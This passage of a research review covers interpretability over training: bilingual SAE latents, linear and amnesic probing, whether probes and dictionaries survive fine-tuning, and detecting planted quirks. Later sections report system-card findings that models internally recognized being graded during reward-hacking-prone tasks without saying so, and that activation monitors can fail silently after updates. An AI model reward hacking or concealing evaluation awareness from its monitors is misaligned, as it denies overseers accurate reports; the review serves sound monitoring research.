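- After 4 × 10⁹ tokens, the share of mixed latents rose again while the scores stayed high. By the end of training, one latent fired on "assign", "assigned" and the Japanese word for "assign", with a score of 0.85. Another fired on "ritual", "ceremonial" and the Japanese word for "ritual", with a score of 0.62.

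Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model first learned categories within each language and later connected them across languages. Their 3.7B model trained on about 4 million tokens per step, so the middle phase covers roughly steps 100 to 1,000. Pythia reaches the same token counts at about steps 200 and 2,000. Whether measured in steps or tokens, coherent categories form around the time when most of Ge's crosscoder features begin in Pythia.

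The contrast with untrained Pythia models is harder to explain. Heap and colleagues found many latents in those models that responded cleanly to single words, and such latents should score 1. The low scores at the first checkpoint of the LLM-jp model may reflect a real difference between the models or the SAEs. They may also come from the way the score penalizes rare exceptions.

The evidence for the last phase also has a gap. A high share of mixed latents and a high overall score do not prove that the mixed latents score highly, since coherent English and Japanese latents could keep the overall score up. The two examples suggest that the mixed latents are coherent too, but a count of latents that are both mixed and coherent at each checkpoint would be better evidence. Varying the 90% cutoff would also help, because a latent whose English share falls from 91% to 89% changes from English to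 mixed.

Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders and found a similar development in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, with some exceptions. They chose checkpoints at 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens because accuracy on verb agreement jumped at 6 billion and leveled off after 55 billion, while the activations kept changing. Because they used a different method and model, their result makes it less likely that the LLM-jp pattern comes from training the SAEs independently.

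### Where the bilingual features are

The layers of the 3.7B model developed similarly up to about 4 × 10⁹ tokens and then diverged. Coherent mixed latents increased most clearly in the middle layers. In the lower layers, the share of mixed latents also rose, but the scores fell. For example, one latent in layer 2 fired on both the English word "on" and the Japanese word for Antarctica.

Inaba and colleagues suggest that the lower layers must distinguish about 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, more than the SAE's 32,768 latents. If so, unrelated words share a latent because the SAE has too few, and the low scores are weak evidence of how the model represents those words. Training a wider SAE on layer 2 would test this.

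In the upper layers, fewer latents were mixed, and latents fired on longer runs of consecutive tokens. One responded to descriptions of building materials, such as "brick and sandstone", and another to Japanese street addresses. Such latents can score low because each token is scored separately, and the number in an address has little in common with the word for "block", even though both belong to the same category. A fall in the score near the top of the model is therefore compatible with the categories becoming more abstract.

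Larger models had more bilingual features. In the middle layers of the 150M model, the mixed share rose less after 4 billion tokens than in the 3.7B model. The 150M model's lower layers kept a high mixed share and low scores throughout training, and its upper layers responded to shorter spans of text. Inaba and colleagues note that an earlier study of individual neurons, by Hongchuan Zeng and others, also found more multilingual understanding in larger models and later in training.

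This trend is more credible than the jump at 410 million parameters in Pythia, because each model had its own dictionary and no mapping was necessary. But some of the settings may still favor the larger model, the middle layers and the end of training:

- Every SAE had 32,768 latents, so the dictionary was much larger relative to the activations of the 150M model. That makes it more likely that a bilingual feature splits into an English latent and a Japanese one.
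- The groups of similar words came from the 3.7B model's own input vectors. A smaller model may group words differently and receive a lower score for it.
- The researchers chose the learning rate for each model size by testing SAEs on the middle layer of the last checkpoint. SAEs for other layers and earlier checkpoints may have learned less well.

Reporting explained variance for every checkpoint and layer would show whether the learning rate matters. Bayazit and colleagues caution that early checkpoints can be hard for sparse dictionaries to reconstruct, although replacing activations with their crosscoders' reconstructions raised the loss by less than 0.2 nats in most cases.

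### Adding bilingual features to an unfinished model

Inaba and colleagues also tested whether bilingual features help the model predict text. They took the 3.7B model at step 10,000, after about 40 billion tokens, when the share of mixed latents in layer 14 was still fairly low. They ran each text through both this checkpoint and the finished model, and encoded the finished model's layer 14 activations with its SAE. They then kept 5,000 latents of one type, decoded them and added a tenth of the result to the activations of the unfinished model:

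X_mid ← X_mid + 0.1 · D(mask ⊙ E(X_full)),

where E and D are the SAE's encoder and decoder, and the mask sets all other latents to zero.

The table gives averages over five runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so lower is better. Translation quality is a COMET-22 score, where higher is better.

| Features added | English perplexity | Japanese perplexity | English to Japanese | Japanese to English |
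|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Mixed | 18.36 | 25.20 | 62.5 | 57.2 |

Mixed features lowered perplexity by 1.8% in English and 2.2% in Japanese. They also improved translation into Japanese the most, but tied with Japanese features for translation into English.

Mixed features bring some benefit in both languages almost by definition, because they fire on both. An English feature rarely fires strongly on Japanese text, so adding English features changes little there. A fairer comparison is within one language, where mixed features still helped more than the language's own features. On English text, mixed features lowered perplexity by 0.34 and English features by 0.17. On Japanese text, mixed features lowered it by 0.58 and Japanese features by 0.45.

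The ranking held when the researchers varied the number of latents and the strength of the addition. Mixed features had the best combined result in all nine settings, although with 1,000 latents at double strength they slightly raised the combined perplexity. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain because the unmodified model's perplexities in these tests, 17.57 on English and 19.54 on Japanese, differ from those in the main results. Its combined perplexity of 15.39 is also lower than either, which is impossible for a combination of the same texts.

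Two alternative explanations remain. Mixed latents may fire more often or more strongly than the others, in which case the experiment simply added more of the finished model's activation. Comparing groups of latents that fire equally often and equally strongly would control for this. The added vectors also come from a finished model that has read the same text, so they can contain its better predictions of the next word. Those predictions might help the unfinished model even if it already had bilingual features.

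## What a readable category allows one to conclude about a model

Suppose a linear probe identifies legal text from one layer of a model with 92% accuracy. That result could help support any of four claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about whether a text is legal. | On new texts, the probe beats guessing, a probe on an untrained model and a classifier that sees only the words. |
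| "Legal text" has its own direction. | The probe still works when related properties, such as formal style, no longer go with the label. |
| The model uses the information. | Removing or changing it affects the output more than a random change of the same size. |
| The same probe will work on another version of the model. | The unchanged probe works on that version's activations. |

A probe trained on one version of a model may keep working on every later version even if none of them uses the category.

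### Harmful, or only harmful-sounding

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted harmful-request probes to four models that had only been pretrained. The prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes ranked an unsafe prompt above a safe one 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 73% for the best classifier that used only the text.

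On prompts from another source, the probes scored 67% to 84% and the text classifier 64%. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The activations contain information about harm, but the directions these probes found partly track how harmful a request sounds.

### Relations that a probe can read but the model does not report

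Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, tested eight models on engineering sketches written as text, each listing geometric elements and their numerical parameters. The models had to name the relation between two elements, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options that included "no constraint". The score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the eight classes.

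| Source of the answer | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 |
| Linear probe on an untrained model | 0.475 to 0.546 |
| Linear probe on a trained model | 0.678 to 0.720 |
| Nonlinear classifier on the raw parameters | 0.697 |
| The trained model's own answer | 0.028 to 0.344 |

Training added 0.174 to 0.220 to the probe's score, about a third of its margin over guessing. The nonlinear classifier did about as well without any language model, so the relations can be worked out from the input, and training mainly makes them easier to read linearly. Liang and colleagues also probed whether a whole sketch had too few, enough or too many constraints. Those scores were slightly higher, at 0.718 to 0.739, but training contributed at most 0.051.

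To get each model's own answers, the researchers had it complete a line naming the relation and compared the probabilities of the eight labels. Mistral-7B chose "coincident" 99.8% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer has a mean F1 of 0.028, because one class scores 0.22 and the other seven score 0. Correcting for each model's general preference for certain labels raised the scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380.

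This comparison favors the probe, which learned the labels from thousands of examples while the models saw none. But the gap remained when the researchers trained probes on only 400 examples. Probes on three of the models then scored 0.61 to 0.63, while the models' own answers scored 0.09 to 0.14. Fine-tuning the models on the same number of examples with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, raised their answers' scores to 0.64 to 0.70. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA may have taught the models to report relations they already represented, or may have changed the representations.

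They also tried steering, adding a vector to the activations to change the output in a chosen way. A vector pointing from "no constraint" to "parallel" produced the intended change in at most 7% of cases, about as often as random vectors did. The models therefore represent relations that do not appear in their answers. They may still use these relations for something else, such as predicting the next coordinate in a sketch, which a test about labels does not measure.

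### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property that is present in its activations. They removed the property and measured whether the model became worse at predicting words. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit a linear classifier for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along the classifier's weights. For a single weight vector w, the new activation is h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w.
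3. Fit another classifier to what remains and repeat, until the classifier is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the model's output layer and measure how many words it predicts correctly.

Suppose "Kenya" is at (4, 2) and "green" at (2, 4), and the weights (1, −1) separate place names from other words. Removing that direction moves both words to (3, 3), so no classifier can tell them apart.

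Any large change to the activations may harm predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy without random directions (%) | Word accuracy without the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
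| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The output layer clearly depends on part of speech. It does not seem to depend on phrase boundaries, although a probe identifies them far more accurately than guessing, which has an accuracy of about 59%. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical dependency as important, but that evidence is weak because removing 738 random directions does almost as much damage as removing dependency information.

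In these tests BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries. The researchers also suggest that the model uses this information in earlier layers, which removing it just before the output cannot detect. Stecher's removal of persistent latents and Ge's attribution scores are also ways to test whether a model uses a feature, applied at training checkpoints.

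### Fine-tuning can change the use of a category

A model's use of a category can change while the category stays about as readable. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with the assistants made from them by post-training. One task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse on average, reducing the distance between the two classes' mean scores by 0.34 in units of their spread.

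Probes identified the true statements among those containing a negation almost perfectly in every model, including several base models that answered questions about them badly. Post-training corrected the answers. When Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into another, the improvement from the middle layers onward came from activations at positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the activations of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. A new ability to answer questions about a category is therefore weak evidence that the category has just emerged.

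### Testing one checkpoint's probe on another

A category can also remain readable while its direction turns, causing a probe trained earlier to fail. Suppose the activations of two classes form round clouds of equal size whose centers are d standard deviations apart. A probe along the line between the centers, with its cutoff halfway, has accuracy Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line later turns by an angle θ, the old probe measures only the separation along its original direction, and its accuracy becomes Φ(d cos θ / 2). A turn of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the separation, 60 degrees leaves half, and 90 degrees leaves none.

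Suppose d is 1 at step 500 and 3 at steps 2,000 and 143,000. The direction turns by 85 degrees between the first two checkpoints and by 30 degrees between the last two, and ends at a right angle to where it started. Testing every probe on every checkpoint gives the following accuracies.

| Probe fitted at | Tested at step 500 | Tested at step 2,000 | Tested at step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | 69% | 55% | 50% |
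| Step 2,000 | 52% | 93% | 90% |
| Step 143,000 | 50% | 90% | 93% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows that the category was weakly readable at step 500 and much more readable by step 2,000. A reader who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the category was absent at step 500. The values in the top row fall to chance even though the category becomes easier to read.

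A shift in the average activation can also ruin a probe's accuracy. Reporting AUC alongside accuracy reveals this problem, because AUC does not change when all scores shift by the same amount.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) includes a table showing how well probes that forecast a model's benchmark performance work at later checkpoints. One type of probe fitted at step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint, while another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56. How long a probe stays accurate therefore depends on its design as well as on changes in the model.

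### Moving dictionaries and steering vectors

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted at one training checkpoint still works at a later one. An SAE fitted to layer 3 of a Pythia-70M model at step 3,000 had an explained variance of 0.91 at that step. On activations from step 143,000, its explained variance was −0.86, worse than always predicting the average. After a Procrustes rotation of the later activations, it rose to 0.73.

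The reported rotation corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between each axis and its rotated position, or about 44 degrees. Rotation therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the failure. McCann describes this as a single data point because it covers one pair of checkpoints, one layer and one model.

An early study of steering vectors had more success without rotation. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) probed 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model for properties such as truthfulness and toxicity. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. The researchers took the checkpoint halfway through pretraining, subtracted its average activation for negative examples from its average for positive ones, and added a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations of AmberChat, the finished chat model.

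A vector taken from the middle of pretraining raised the share of AmberChat's answers judged truthful from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a vector taken from AmberChat itself. The mid-pretraining vector also had side effects, such as lowering the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 36.6% to 33.6%. A direction from the middle of pretraining can therefore influence a model after fine-tuning. The experiment did not cover early pretraining, when directions in Pythia turned most sharply.

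### Do probes survive fine-tuning?

Tsatsos applied the four harmful-request probes, unchanged, to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a model trained on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the models trained on DeepSeek's examples, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angle alone would predict. This is probably because some of the turn was in directions that do not affect the probe's score.

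*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more frequent failures. Duan froze probes for four safety-related properties and tested them after various updates to two chat models. After fine-tuning with small adapters such as LoRA, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, AUC fell by that much in 1% to 3% of tests. Probes for personal information were the most fragile.

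The updated models usually still contained the information. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran unlabeled texts through the old and new versions and used the paired activations to fit a map between them. In further tests, this map restored every probe that needed repair, without new labels.

Some of the disagreement comes from which property is probed. Duan's most stable probe used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos and had a large drop in only 8% of tests. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary XSTest probes deteriorated after fine-tuning on refusals. A developer therefore has to measure transfer again after each round of fine-tuning.

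The results for dictionaries are also mixed. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, but the same approach failed on an early Gemma model.

### Training methods change what the tools find

The way a developer trains a behavior into a model affects how easily researchers can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models of about a billion parameters, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

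One tool the researchers tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave it activations from texts unrelated to the quirk. It identified the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only 11% when they had blended the quirk into the developer's original preference data, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers. It averaged 16% on 96 further models that they trained on the answers of models that already had a quirk. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

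These tests show that a tool's success on a model with one training history is weak evidence that it will succeed on a model with another, even when the two models behave alike. Changing only the source of the training examples also changed the scores, while changing their order made little difference for the one quirk tested. The tests measured whether a tool can discover an unknown habit, so they do not show that a probe with labeled examples would fail.

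The tools usually worked better when they could compare a model with the version from before it learned the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues note that many of the most advanced real-world models have no natural point of comparison. Earlier checkpoints might serve as one, but they differ from the finished model in much more than a single behavior.

### Monitoring a model while it trains

*Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the case for such monitoring. Developers now rely mostly on methods based on models' outputs and actions, such as training on human feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. The survey argues that these methods can miss sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. Researchers hope that examining a model's internals will help them detect and control such failures.

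Anthropic has tried this on its own models and describes the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with them. One example is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7. An outside summary of the card (*Section 4b* and *White-Box Interpretability*) describes the method. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through one post-training snapshot. It also sampled transcripts at intervals during post-training and checked them for features related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading), deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress.

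Digital Applied (2026) summarizes results from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 9, 2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In coding tasks with a high risk of reward hacking, about 24% of training episodes contained internal signs that the model recognized it was being graded. The model almost never mentioned this in its text, so someone reading only the transcripts would have missed nearly all of it. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself.

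Anthropic similarly reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behavior.

These measurements cover post-training, so they do not show when a category first appeared in pretraining. Using a dictionary from one snapshot also limits comparisons over time, because a feature can seem to weaken when its direction changes. Running all the transcripts through that snapshot avoids this problem, but the results then describe how the snapshot represents the text, not how the model represented it at the time.

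Researchers who doubt that interpretability tools are ready cite the tools' error rates. Szablewski and colleagues say their results "raise doubts about the reliability of the current interpretability methods", which often missed quirks even when a reference model was available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also says it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioral tests miss.

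Even a probe for a known category can fail without warning. Tsatsos set a cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from the other source. Duan warns that a probe's failure after fine-tuning goes unnoticed unless someone tests it again. The evidence therefore supports monitoring known categories with probes that developers refit and recalibrate at each checkpoint, using labeled examples that include difficult cases. It gives much less support for concluding that a model has no hidden problem when an SAE reveals none.
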